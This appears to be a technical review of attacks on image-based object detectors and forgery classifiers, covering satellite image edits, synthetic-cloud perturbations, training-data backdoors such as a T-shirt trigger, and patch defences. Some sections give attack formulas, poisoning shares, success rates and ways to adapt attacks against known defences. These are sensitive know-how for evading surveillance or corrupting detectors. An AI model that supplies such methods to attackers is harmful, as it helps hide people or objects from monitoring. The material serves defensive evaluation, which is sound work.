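An adversary with access to stored images can add, remove or disguise objects in them, and software that detects such edits is much less reliable on unfamiliar forgeries. Corrupting a detector's training data can be even more powerful. In one filmed test, about 500 altered training images caused three detectors to miss anyone wearing a particular T-shirt. The same method mostly failed on a fourth detector. The published tests used research models, not working surveillance systems.

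### Changing an image before the detector receives it

The methods differ in the access they need and in whether they would also deceive a person.

| Change | Access needed | Knowledge of the detector | Would it deceive an analyst? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | Write access to the image file | A copy or a good surrogate | No, the object stays visible |
| Synthetic cloud or haze | Write access to the image file | A copy or a good surrogate | Perhaps, since clouds are common |
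| Inserted or erased object | Write access to the image file | None | Yes, if well made |
| Altered training images or labels | A role in supplying or labelling data | Often little | Not applicable |
| Altered training procedure | A role in training the model | Full control | Not applicable |

Sun, Fu and colleagues, in *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection*, disguise the pixel changes as weather. They compute each pixel of the cloudy image as

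I′ = I · E · (1 − M) + M,

where I is the original brightness from 0 to 1, E is an exposure factor and M is the density of the cloud. With normal exposure, a pixel of brightness 0.4 under a cloud of density 0.3 becomes 0.58. The attack adjusts E and M to increase the model's error, within limits that let this pixel move by about nine steps on the usual 256-step scale. A second network penalises clouds that look unnatural.

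Sun and colleagues attacked a model that marks conspicuous objects pixel by pixel instead of drawing boxes around them. Ordinary synthetic cloud alone lowered the model's F-measure, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, from 0.905 to 0.825, so they sensibly use the cloudy images as the baseline for measuring their attack.

Inserting or erasing an object requires no knowledge of the detector, because the edited picture shows a different scene. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, made 30 such forgeries by adding AI-generated objects or pieces of other images to real satellite images. The team matched the added objects' sizes in metres and chose sensible positions for them by hand. This much work is practical for an adversary hiding one site, but not for one altering a whole archive.

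### Would an intruder choose a subtle edit?

An intruder who can edit images may have more damaging options. Smith and Ingram (2025) argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones if the attacker already has access. Such an attacker could tamper with the model's parameters, slow the system down or flood it with false alarms, and one with access to the analysis software could also delete the alert.

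But imagery often passes between separate services. A satellite operator may send an image to a distributor, which stores it in a cloud archive, from which an analysis company downloads it. An intruder who breaks into the archive gains no control over the company's detector or alerts, so editing the image may be their best option. Every other customer who downloads that image also gets the edited version.

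This reply is stronger for erased objects than for faint pixel changes. An intruder in the archive probably doesn't have the company's detector and would have to design the pixel changes on a different model. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks built that way did only about a third as much damage. A convincing erasure fools any detector, and the analyst too. Its main weakness is that another operator may have photographed the same site.

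### How well software finds manipulated satellite images

Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, published a much larger benchmark of 18,410 images. Its forgeries include 7,500 fully synthetic images from eight generators and 2,410 real images with local edits. These edits copy content within an image, paste it from another image, or use a generator to fill or redraw an area.

The team trained five forgery classifiers, which label a whole image real or fake. It then tested the classifiers on images like those in the training data, on images from new generators, and on images where both the generators and the sources of real photographs were new.

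| Classifier | Familiar material | New generators | New generators and real sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |

Co-Spy did worst in the last column because it labelled 46 per cent of the real images fake. Real satellite images vary with sensor and processing, and a classifier can mistake an image from an unfamiliar source for a forgery.

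Even the best result would mean many false alarms in daily use. On the hardest test, DINOv3-sup caught 72 per cent of fakes but wrongly flagged 7 per cent of real images. If one image in 1,000 were forged, a batch of 100,000 would produce 72 correct alarms and about 7,000 false ones.

These scores also concern wholly synthetic images, whereas someone hiding a vehicle would more likely edit a small part of a real photo. For local edits, the team tested software that marks the altered pixels, using an F1 score where 1 is a perfect match. One such program, TruFor, scored 0.95 on an older collection after training on it, but only 0.27 on GDD. Training on GDD raised its GDD score to 0.80. That figure may be optimistic, because the same generator made all the generated edits in both training and testing. Objects copied within the same image were among the hardest edits to locate, probably because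 their colour and noise match the surroundings.

*Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* compares how well 20 model architectures detect generated edits, adversarial patches and small pixel changes. The models had most trouble telling small pixel changes from authentic images. They identified generated edits and patches more easily when the test resembled the training data, but had difficulty with new variants and new image sources. An analyst can look for an erased vehicle in another operator's image, but a small pixel change leaves the vehicle visible, so it needs a different check.

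### How a backdoor enters a detector

Poisoning changes the detector's behaviour instead of the image it receives later. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, assume that the adversary publishes a corrupted dataset and has no access to the training process. To make people disappear, the adversary chooses a trigger, such as a small chessboard pattern, and adds it to some of the training images:

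x′ = α · t + (1 − α) · x.

Here x is the original image, t is the trigger and α sets how visible the trigger is. The adversary then deletes the box around each person who carries the trigger. The victim mixes these images with clean ones and trains the detector as usual.

Training raises the score of a box around a person in a clean image but lowers it in a poisoned image, where the label omits the person. Because the trigger is the only consistent difference between the clean and poisoned images, the detector learns to treat it as evidence that no person is there.

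Other label changes cause different errors, which *ODPure* (2026) groups into disappearance, generation and misclassification. Chan and colleagues tested four attacks on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, with "person" as the target class.

| Intended effect | Change to the labels | Training images altered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a person | Delete the person's box | 20% | 55–80% |
| Create a false person | Add a box around the trigger | 10% | 95–98% |
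| Make a nearby object a "person" | Change that object's class | 30% | 59–88% |
| Make every object a "person" | Change every class | 30% | 47–76% |

Hiding a person is harder than creating a false object, because the trigger has to cancel the evidence that the person is present. Covering part of the person explains little of the effect. The same trigger made fewer than 5 per cent of people disappear when tested on a detector without the backdoor. Chan and colleagues report that the backdoors reduced performance on clean images by less than 10 per cent. But the tests were digital, and few adversaries could corrupt a fifth of someone else's dataset.

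### An ordinary T-shirt as the trigger

Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, needed to poison a much smaller share of the training data and used a real object. They bought a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, filmed volunteers wearing it, and drew boxes around everyone except the wearer. They also filmed people in black and yellow versions of the shirt and labelled them normally, so that the detector would learn to miss only people wearing the blue one. The 502 poisoned images made up about 3 per cent of the training set, and the team later added 50 more taken in poor light or from farther away.

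In new videos, the poisoned YOLOv3 model missed the person wearing the blue shirt in 98 per cent of frames on average, at distances of up to 10 metres. It still detected the other people in the shots. Its mAP on clean images was 86.1, compared with 86.2 for an unpoisoned model, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning.

The T-shirt needs no optimised pattern, because the detector has learned to respond to it. It looks ordinary and works at distances where adversarial shirts fail, but only while the bear on it is visible. In one video the wearer turns in a full circle. The paper reports a 100 per cent success rate against the detector CenterNet in this video, but also states that the detector finds the wearer when the bear is out of view, so the success rates probably leave out those frames. A tracker could pick up the wearer as soon as they turned around.

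The same poisoned data hid the wearer from Faster R-CNN in only 14 per cent of frames. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the detector's proposal stage, which learns from a random sample of background regions that seldom includes the unlabelled person. The rate rose to 94 per cent when the team also changed the training procedure, but this requires control over how the victim's model is trained.

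Poisoning a small share of the training data can have a large effect. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) uses patterns on clothing as triggers. Its attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of the data was poisoned, and 58 per cent of the time when 1 per cent was. Raising the poisoned share from 5 to 50 per cent increased the success rate by only five points. Mean average precision (mAP) on clean images stayed near 55 throughout.

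### Is altering the data enough?

Later tests give a less favourable picture of poisoning by data alone. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, retested earlier attacks that hide objects of any class. They also built an attack, BadDet+, that changes the training loss. For every candidate box that overlaps an object carrying the trigger, it adds the penalty

−log[1 − σ(z − τ)],

where z is the model's raw score for the object's true class, τ is a threshold and σ converts the difference to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is about 0.05 when z is three below the threshold and about 3 when it is three above, so training strongly discourages the correct answer.

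The table compares BadDet+ with an attack that only adds triggers and deletes boxes. DINO is a transformer-based detector, unrelated to the forgery classifier above. The mAP figures are for clean images, before and after the backdoor is added.

| Detector | Objects hidden, data only | mAP, data only | Objects hidden, BadDet+ | mAP, BadDet+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 35% | 39.2 → 37.3 | 97% | 39.2 → 38.0 |
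| Faster R-CNN | 40% | 37.0 → 36.6 | 98% | 37.0 → 36.1 |
| DINO | 97% | 50.4 → 38.0 | 98% | 50.4 → 44.4 |

Altering the data worked very well on DINO but lowered its mAP by 12 points, which a buyer with an independent test set would probably notice. On traffic signs, a similar attack lowered DINO's mAP by only three points. It hid 70 per cent of real signs bearing a physical trigger from DINO, but fewer than 1 per cent from Faster R-CNN. BadDet+ hid 60 to 85 per cent of the real signs across four detectors.

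These results are more consistent with the T-shirt study than they seem. Teaching a detector to ignore one class of object with one distinctive shirt is probably easier than teaching it to ignore any object with a small blue square. Both studies found that poisoning the training data alone was unreliable against Faster R-CNN. Chan and colleagues got better results on that detector, but they poisoned a larger share of the images than Ma and colleagues did and had only one class to hide.

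Dunnett and colleagues also found that an attack can have a high success rate and still leave many correct labels in place. On everyday photographs, BadDet's misclassification attack made the detector produce the wrong label for over 99 per cent of objects, but the detector also kept the correct label for 45 to 76 per cent of them. A system that alerts on the correct label would still have raised many of those alerts.

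An attacker who controls training can disable the whole detector. In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) train a model with a backdoor, so that a trigger anywhere in the image makes it either treat every region as background or report many false objects. They leave the labels correct and change the loss function. Fixed patterns rarely trigger a backdoor in real scenes, so they use natural objects such as a basketball, shown in varied forms during training. They report that the attack reduced Faster R-CNN's performance by about 99.9 per cent in one test. On a busy street, though, an operator would soon notice that the detector had stopped marking any objects.

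### Backdoors in satellite imagery

There is much less evidence for overhead images. *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery* (2023) studies adversarial attacks on geospatial systems, but the filmed backdoor tests above took place near the ground. A T-shirt half a metre wide would span less than two pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel. Dunnett and colleagues discarded triggers smaller than four pixels across, or 1.2 metres at that resolution.

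A backdoor might suit satellite images better than an adversarial patch because its trigger can be a plain block of colour, which survives the loss of detail that ruins a fine pattern. This is conjecture until someone photographs such a trigger from high altitude. Viewing angle also matters, and *DETOUR* (2026) compares backdoors by whether their triggers work from several viewpoints and at any position in the image.

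### Systems that learn from their own footage

An operator may retrain a detector on footage from its own cameras to adapt it to the site. Anyone who walks past those cameras then contributes to the training data without accessing the network. An adversary could try to plant a backdoor by staging scenes in front of the cameras.

Ma and colleagues showed that staged footage can carry a backdoor, but they also controlled the labels. If people label the operator's footage, they will normally draw a box around the person in the blue T-shirt, and the detector will learn to detect people wearing it. If the current detector labels the footage, it will usually find the wearer as well. The adversary would need that detector to miss the wearer repeatedly, and these studies didn't test whether staging alone could cause this.

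Some attacks leave the labels correct. *TransCAB* (2022) plants a T-shirt backdoor this way, but the attacker supplies the data. Dunnett and colleagues' Align method adds triggers to the background so the detector learns to associate them with the absence of an object. In principle, someone could imitate this by leaving trigger objects in empty parts of a scene. In digital tests, a version with triggers of varying size hid 55 to 80 per cent of objects but lowered mAP on clean images by 2 to 12 points. It also put several triggers in each poisoned image, which would look odd in real footage. Poisoning a camera system purely by staging scenes is therefore still conjecture.

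### What a signature can prove

A camera can protect an image by signing it at capture. It computes a hash, a short number that changes if any pixel changes, and signs it with a secret key stored in the camera. Anyone with the matching public key can later recompute the hash and check it against the signature. An intruder who erases a vehicle from an archived image can't produce a valid new signature without the secret key.

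Legitimate processing also changes the pixels. Satellite operators correct colours, align images with maps and cut them into tiles, and each of these steps invalidates the original signature. A provenance record solves this by listing every step. Each service signs its output together with the hash of its input, so a customer can trace the image back to the sensor and see which services changed it. The record helps only if the customer checks it, and someone who steals a service's key can sign a forgery.

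A valid signature doesn't show that the scene was free of deception. The camera will sign a picture of an adversarial shirt, a decoy aircraft or a scene staged to poison training data, and it will sign an image that interference corrupted before signing. The signature also doesn't guarantee that the image's label is correct. Dataset owners would have to sign the labels separately, and even then an authorised annotator could omit a box.

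Smith and Ingram recommend signatures or checksums for pretrained models. These can show that a model file is the one its supplier released, but not that the supplier trained it on clean data. One proposed defence for satellite analysis therefore includes quality control of data and models as well as access control.

### Searching for a backdoor

Normal testing catches only poisoning that causes errors on ordinary images. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of poisoned detectors in military applications, points out that testers would notice if a model failed on an entire class without any trigger. A backdoor goes unnoticed because the test images don't contain its trigger.

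Chan and colleagues propose a check called Detector Cleanse, which runs while the detector is in use. It blends pieces of 100 clean objects into each predicted box and measures the entropy of the resulting class scores, which is low when one class dominates and high when the scores are spread out:

H = −Σ p log p.

A trigger that forces the class "person" keeps the entropy unusually low no matter what the software blends in, while a trigger that hides people tends to raise it. The check flags an image when the average entropy falls outside the normal range.

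In a test on 500 clean and 500 poisoned images, the check's most accurate setting for the hiding attack gave 88.6 per cent accuracy, with 9.0 per cent false acceptances and 2.4 per cent false rejections. These figures add up to 100, which suggests that the error rates are shares of all 1,000 images. If so, the check missed 18 per cent of the poisoned images and flagged about 5 per cent of the clean ones. At 30 frames a second, that would mean more than one false alarm a second.

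Other methods inspect the model itself. ODSCAN tries to reconstruct a trigger by searching for a small change that causes a consistent error. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), ODSCAN fails when the attack has no specific victim and target classes, such as an attack that makes the detector miss every object. The same paper reports that another method, which compares a detector's internal modules, works only on two-stage detectors.

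An operator who can't find a backdoor can try to weaken it by retraining the detector on clean images. This lowered the success rate of Ma and colleagues' T-shirt trigger against CenterNet from 99 to 79 per cent. Dunnett and colleagues retrained their models on 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the BadDet+ attack still hid more than 40 per cent of objects. More clean images might weaken a backdoor further, but the operator can't measure the improvement without knowing the trigger.

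## Which defences work, and do they hold against an adversary who knows them?

Software that finds and blanks out adversarial patches can restore much of a detector's accuracy, but mostly against attackers who don't know about it. When researchers designed clothing patterns with the defence in mind, four well-known defences of this kind left the detector with an average precision below 5 out of 100. Training the detector on attacks works better against informed attackers, especially when combined with a filter, but it takes computing time and sometimes lowers accuracy. Informed attackers can also still hide some people and cars.

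### Removing the patch before detection

Most defences leave the detector unchanged and clean up the image before detection. They mark a suspicious area, then paint it black or fill it in. They differ in how they find the area.

Some defences use a network trained on examples of patches. SAC (Segment and Complete) marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, NAPGuard draws boxes around whole patches, and Adyolo adds "patch" as an extra class to a YOLO detector. PAD needs no examples. It searches for areas whose content has little to do with their surroundings and whose image quality differs from the rest of the image, then outlines them with SAM, a large general-purpose segmentation model.

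Other defences rely on properties that most patches share. LGS (local gradients smoothing) marks areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Jedi marks areas of high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict. Entropy ranges from zero for a plain grey wall to 8 bits for an area that uses all 256 brightness levels equally often. Zmask marks the pixels that cause unusually strong responses in the detector's internal features.

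A generative model can also serve as a reference for what ordinary images look like. NutNet splits the image into blocks, compresses each one and rebuilds it with a network trained to rebuild only ordinary content well. A block that differs greatly from its rebuilt copy is probably part of a patch. DIFFender uses a text-guided diffusion model to locate the patch and repaint the area.

### How the defences compare

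Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences on 11 detectors. Using 13 attack methods, they made 94 patches with full knowledge of the detector but not of the defence, and inserted them into 94,000 images. Two of the defences are certified, meaning they come with a proof for patches within set limits. The table shows how the other nine performed against patches that hide people. Its AP figures for unaltered images come from the paper's supplement.

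| Defence | Mean AP with patches | Lowest AP with patches | Mean AP without patches | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | 92.7 | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 89.4 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 91.4 | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 92.7 | 0.46 s |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | 86.6 | 0.83 s |
| Adyolo | 63.1 | 26.6 | 92.7 | 0.06 s |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 92.7 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 87.9 | 3.4 s |
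| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 | 91.0 | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 86.6 | 12 s |

NutNet recovers about three quarters of the AP that the patches removed, and SAC about half. No defence could recover all of it, because a blacked-out patch still covers part of the person. A test with plain patches of the same size would have shown how much of the remaining loss comes from the patch covering the body.

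PAD is about as accurate as NutNet, but it takes 30 seconds per image, so it would need 15 minutes to process one second of ordinary video. NutNet could handle about 14 frames a second on the same hardware. PAD's speed might be acceptable for a satellite image that an agency analyses once a day.

The averages don't show that NutNet made detection worse on YOLOv7, the newest detector in the comparison. Under attack by the patches, AP was 65.1 without any defence and 63.7 with NutNet. NutNet also cut the AP on unaltered images from 95.6 to 87.2, probably because it erased too much of the ordinary scene. NAPGuard raised the AP under attack to 77.7. Operators therefore have to test even the defence with the best average on the detector they use.

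Some defences also work against appearing attacks, which make a detector report objects that aren't there. In a test on six detectors, PAD and NutNet removed every false person. Adyolo mostly made the results slightly worse, because its added "patch" class didn't stop the detector from also reporting the patch as a person.

### Accurate patch detection isn't enough

How accurately a defence marks the patch is a poor guide to how well it protects the detector, though developers often judge defences this way. Against the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues, the area NAPGuard marked had an overlap (IoU) of 65 per cent with the true patch, while NutNet's had 21 per cent. Yet AP was almost the same, at 74.4 with NAPGuard and 72.3 with NutNet. Erasing parts of a patch can be enough to stop it working, because it works as a whole. Marking some extra background lowers the overlap score but does little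 harm unless the extra area covers the person.

The defences found larger patches more easily, but the detector then found fewer people, presumably because less of each person remained visible.

Zheng and colleagues also found that defences help less against patches that look natural. The table compares two conspicuous patterns with two natural-looking pictures of dogs.

| Pattern | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
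|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' patch | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 | 68.4 |
| Hu and colleagues' repeating texture | 44.4 | 58.8 | 68.2 | 80.2 | 72.8 |
| NAP, a generated dog | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Lin and colleagues' diffusion-model dog | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 81.3 | 84.6 |

SAC had practically no effect on the dog patches, but they were weak attacks to begin with. Even with no defence, the detector found more people behind them than it found behind the 2019 patch with SAC. An attacker who only wants to avoid the detector would still do better with the 2019 patch against SAC, NutNet or PAD. Against NAPGuard, the 2019 patch and the diffusion-model dog did about equally well. The natural-looking patches make more sense for an attacker who also has to walk past a guard.

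Zheng and colleagues attribute the defences' weakness against natural-looking patches to training data, because a defence that has learned from bright, abstract patterns doesn't recognise a dog as a patch. The usual explanation was that natural patches contain less fine detail, but they measured the detail and found little difference. Retraining three defences on their larger collection of patches raised AP by an average of 15 points. NAPGuard improved from 71.4 to 85.7 against the diffusion-model dog. The benefit was uneven for unfamiliar patches. Against one that was missing from the collection, AP rose from 4.2 to 71.3 with SAC but only from 18.3 to 22.4 with Adyolo.

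For a physical test, the team photographed 30 of the patches with a phone, at distances of 3 to 9 metres, in five levels of light and from various angles, taking 18 frames of each patch (540 in total). Defences that did well in software generally did well here too, except for PAD, which often mistook people for patches and erased them. All the defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of the front, where AP was 30 to 50 per cent lower than at other angles. The undefended detector did better at longer distances, as in the earlier T-shirt tests, with AP rising from about 60 close to the camera to 85 at 9 metres.

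### Attacks designed against the defence

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence to get around it. If the defence is a neural network, the attacker can add its output to the loss, so that the optimisation lowers both the detector's score for the person and the chance that the defence marks the patch. If the defence blocks the gradient, the attacker can compute the gradient as though the image had passed through unchanged, an approximation that often works. The attacker can also restrict the pattern so that it lacks the property the defence relies on.

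Zheng and colleagues found SAC easy to defeat with such attacks. LGS also failed, because it marks sharp differences between neighbouring pixels and an attacker can make the patch smoother. The standard patch loss already has a smoothness term, so the attacker has to do little more than increase its weight.

Jedi and Zmask held up better against attackers who knew about them, because evading either defence weakens the attack. A patch needs low entropy to get past Jedi, which leaves little room for the detail that fools the detector. Zmask looks for strong responses inside the detector, and a patch that causes only weak ones can't easily outweigh the evidence for a person.

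PAD and DIFFender resisted instead because the attackers couldn't compute a useful gradient through PAD's segmentation model, and because DIFFender's diffusion model gives a slightly different result each time. These obstacles are less reassuring, since a better way of estimating the gradient might remove them. Against PAD, the attackers had to use an indirect attack that made the patch resemble its surroundings, and the failure of that attack is only weak evidence that a more direct one would fail.

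The tests may also have been too easy. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reused the adaptive attacks from the original papers on SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, according to its supplement. The apparent strength of Jedi, Zmask and DIFFender therefore rests on attacks that their own developers designed, and developers have little incentive to break their own method.

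Another team, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), tested several of the same defences with new adaptive attacks in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. They attacked Faster R-CNN with two kinds of patch pasted onto photographs and two kinds of clothing worn by computer-rendered people. The figures are AP, and ASD is their own defence.

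| Defence | Patch on a board | Patch on a T-shirt | Repeating texture on clothing | Camouflage-style clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| LGS | 24.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| SAC | 57.7 | 35.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 27.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| ASD | 58.8 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |

Jedi again held up fairly well against the board, and LGS again failed. SAC did better than in the earlier comparison, which suggests the details of the adaptive attack matter a lot. None of the defences helped much against clothing. A pattern over the whole garment is harder to locate than a square, and erasing it removes most of the person.

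Attacks work much better when they are designed with the defence in mind. The same team ran the defences on existing videos of people in printed adversarial clothes, which had been optimised against an undefended detector. Jedi achieved an AP of 80.4 on the repeating texture in those videos, compared with 2.3 when the attack took Jedi into account. The tests also differ in that the first used film and the second used rendered images, but a high score against an attack that ignores the defence clearly can't show that the defence is safe from an informed attacker.

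### Training the detector on attacks

Adversarial training changes the detector instead of the image. In each round, software computes an attack on the current detector, adds it to the training images, and adjusts the detector to find the objects anyway. In the notation used for attacks, the developer looks for the weights w that minimise

E over x and y of [ max over δ of J( f_w(x + δ), y ) ],

where δ is the attacker's change to image x, y stands for the correct boxes and J is the detector's total loss. The inner maximum is what makes this expensive. If the software takes ten steps to compute each attack, every training step needs about eleven passes through the network instead of one.

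How well adversarial training protects a detector depends on which attacks it uses. Earlier work mostly trained on faint changes to every pixel, which an attacker can't reproduce with printed objects. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on small patches alone gives poor protection against clothing printed with adversarial patterns. In its tests, doubling the patch size made the detector less robust, perhaps because the patches obscured too much of the object for the detector to learn anything.

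PBCAT therefore combines small, strong patches with faint noise over the entire image. It places a patch at a random position in each object's box, since the detector could use a patch in a fixed position to locate the box. It then divides the patch into squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where the detector is most sensitive. It uses the same gradient calculation to strengthen the attack and to adjust the detector, so training takes about as much computation as normal.

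With PBCAT, Faster R-CNN reached an AP of 60.2 against the repeating texture and 56.4 against camouflage-style clothing, both under adaptive attack. The first figure is 29.7 points higher than the best previous defence achieved. The detector still misses many people, but it no longer fails completely.

### Combining a filter with a trained detector

ASD (Adversarial Spectrum Defense), the filter that Zhang and colleagues developed, works best with a detector that has already had adversarial training. It marks areas with strong contrast at several levels of detail. In a block of four pixels, with a and b above c and d, one of its measures is

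(b + d − a − c) / 2.

The horizontal measure is 0 for an even grey and 1 for a black column beside a white one. The software calculates similar measures for the vertical and diagonal directions, then repeats the calculation on progressively coarser versions of the image. It blurs any area where the combined value exceeds 0.17.

An attacker can avoid the filter by using only greys between 0.415 and 0.585. Even the sharpest stripes then give a value of (0.585 + 0.585 − 0.415 − 0.415) / 2 = 0.17, which isn't above the threshold. This low-contrast patch cut the AP of an ordinary detector to 58.8. But standard adversarial training protects against faint changes, and the trained detector scored 92.7 against the same kind of patch. If the attacker raises the contrast to overcome the training, the filter blurs the patch.

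| Defence, all with adversarial training | Patch on a board | Patch on a T-shirt | Repeating texture on clothing | Camouflage-style clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| With NAPGuard | 82.1 | 36.8 | 27.6 | 41.3 |
| With ASD | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

These are among the strongest results against adaptive attacks, and AP without an attack stayed at 96. The full method takes 57 milliseconds per image instead of 23 because it runs the detector on four versions of each image. The method did less well on other detectors. The adversarially trained YOLOv8 scored only 66 on unaltered images, even after the team replaced part of the network because the original lost too much accuracy in training. Operators who depend on small, fast YOLO models may have to give up more accuracy than the Faster R-CNN results suggest.

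In the videos of printed clothes, adversarial training alone raised AP from 0.2 to 99.0 for the repeating texture and from 5.9 to 100 for the camouflage style. So an attacker who relies on a pattern made for an ordinary detector would fail almost completely. The test used 192 frames of each kind of clothing, from only six videos.

### What happens when both sides keep adapting

An attacker can respond to a hardened detector by training a new patch against it, and the defender can then add that patch to the training data. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) repeated this cycle for several rounds with YOLOv10. They varied the number of patches per round and whether the detector also trained on patches from earlier rounds.

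The detector's AP for people, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 on unaltered photographs and 0.52 with plain grey patches. When the defender used only one new patch per round, adversarial patches lowered AP by a further 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16. Only about half of the people in the test had patches, so the effect on someone wearing one was probably larger.

Later detectors generally did better than earlier ones, and the training hardly affected accuracy on unaltered images. But newly trained patches still worked, and the detectors did not fully regain their grey-patch performance in any version of the experiment. Detectors trained on only the newest patches tended to lose some of their resistance to old ones, but including all the earlier patches in the training fixed this. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone isn't enough.

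The later patches also tended to work better than first-round patches on 21 other, unhardened YOLO detectors, at least when the defender kept the old patches in training. A defender who publishes a hardened model may therefore give attackers a better surrogate. Each new patch took about three and a half hours to make on one consumer graphics card, while the defender has to train the detector for 100 passes through a large dataset and then update every system that uses it.

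Adversarial training can also fail against attacks that differ from those used in training. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector trained on patched stop signs. The training cut one attack's success rate on stop signs from 73 to 19 per cent, but a patch for hiding people still worked 68 per cent of the time, about as often as on an ordinary detector.

### Aerial detectors with few training images

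Adversarial training normally needs a lot of labelled data, but a drone operator or an agency watching one site may have only a few hundred labelled images. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) designed a method that needs less labelled data and tested it on the street scene and roof patches from Du and colleagues' 2021 study, with 780 images for training and 63 for testing.

During training, ARMOR puts patches of random pixels on the cars instead of computing attacks, so that the detector learns to find a car with something on its roof. It also blacks out everything outside the cars' boxes, so that the detector learns from the cars and not their surroundings. The detector trains first on normal images, then on the blacked-out ones, and finally on a mixture of both.

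Under an adaptive attack, the detector's average score for a car was 0.14 after ordinary training with simulated weather. Adding random patches raised it to 0.25, and then blacking out the backgrounds raised it to 0.59. But the detector now reported many cars that weren't there, because it had learned to treat anything that wasn't black as a car. Adding the normal images back removed most of these false alarms and raised the score to 0.62.

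| Average score for a car | Ordinary training | PAD | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Random patch, digital | 0.78–0.90 | 0.78–0.90 | 0.87 |
| Patch made for the original model, digital | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Same kind of patch, printed | 0.38 | not tested | 0.75 |

Under the adaptive attack, the other defences scored between 0.14 and 0.30, which gives the 0.32 improvement that Wang and colleagues report. If anything, the comparison favoured PAD and two other defences, because they faced a patch designed to fool the ordinary detector they protect, while ARMOR faced one designed to fool ARMOR. PAD again did worse than expected from its results in the large benchmark. In one example it found only one of two patches, possibly because the patches were smooth and the street contained building sites that looked just as unusual.

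The average score was 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the detector would still miss roughly a quarter of the cars at a threshold of 0.50. Wang and colleagues also found a stronger adaptive attack by starting from a random pattern instead of an existing patch. It lowered the average to 0.48, so a typical car would be just below the threshold.

The test with printed patches supports the method, but the attacker in that test didn't know about the defence. ARMOR also had trouble with motion blur. In a test with palm-sized model cars, its average score without a patch was 0.65, compared with 0.95 after ordinary training. With a printed patch it was 0.59, compared with 0.23. An operator using ARMOR to watch fast traffic would gain protection against patches but detect ordinary cars less accurately.

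### Changing the detector from frame to frame

An operator can also make the target harder to predict. In earlier tests, patches and image changes built on one detector often did less damage to another, so replacing the model occasionally should weaken some attacks. AdROD goes further, creating new versions of the detector for every frame. A small network turns random numbers into changes to the detector's weights, and the same numbers determine how the software shuffles pixels within 4-by-4 blocks. Each version learns to process images with its own shuffle. Even an attacker who knows the entire method can't know the next random numbers.

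Shuffling alone is harmful. The table gives results for a patch on stop signs, where attack success includes a wrong label or a badly placed box.

| Version | Attack success rate | mAP without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 73% | 56.2 |
| Shuffled pixels, no retraining | 83% | 13.2 |
| Retrained with shuffled pixels | 50% | 47.6 |
| Varied weights only | 61% | 54.4 |
| Varied weights and shuffled pixels | 20% | 42.4 |
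| Full method | 20% | 54.1 |

An ordinary detector misses more objects of every kind, including the signs, when images are shuffled. The full method regains most of the lost accuracy by combining the results of ten varied detectors with those of the ordinary one. If the ten disagree strongly about a low-scoring box, the method treats this as evidence of an attack and keeps the box instead of discarding it as a false alarm.

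Wu and colleagues designed AdROD for self-driving cars, but they also tested it against patches that hide people. With AdROD, the attack success rate was 17 per cent for a rectangular patch and 9 per cent for a square one, down from 69 and 59 per cent. For a printed patch on a stop sign outdoors, the average attack success rate fell to 2.5 per cent. It remained higher in recordings from a vehicle security competition, falling from 76 to 31 per cent for one patch and from 72 to 22 per cent for another.

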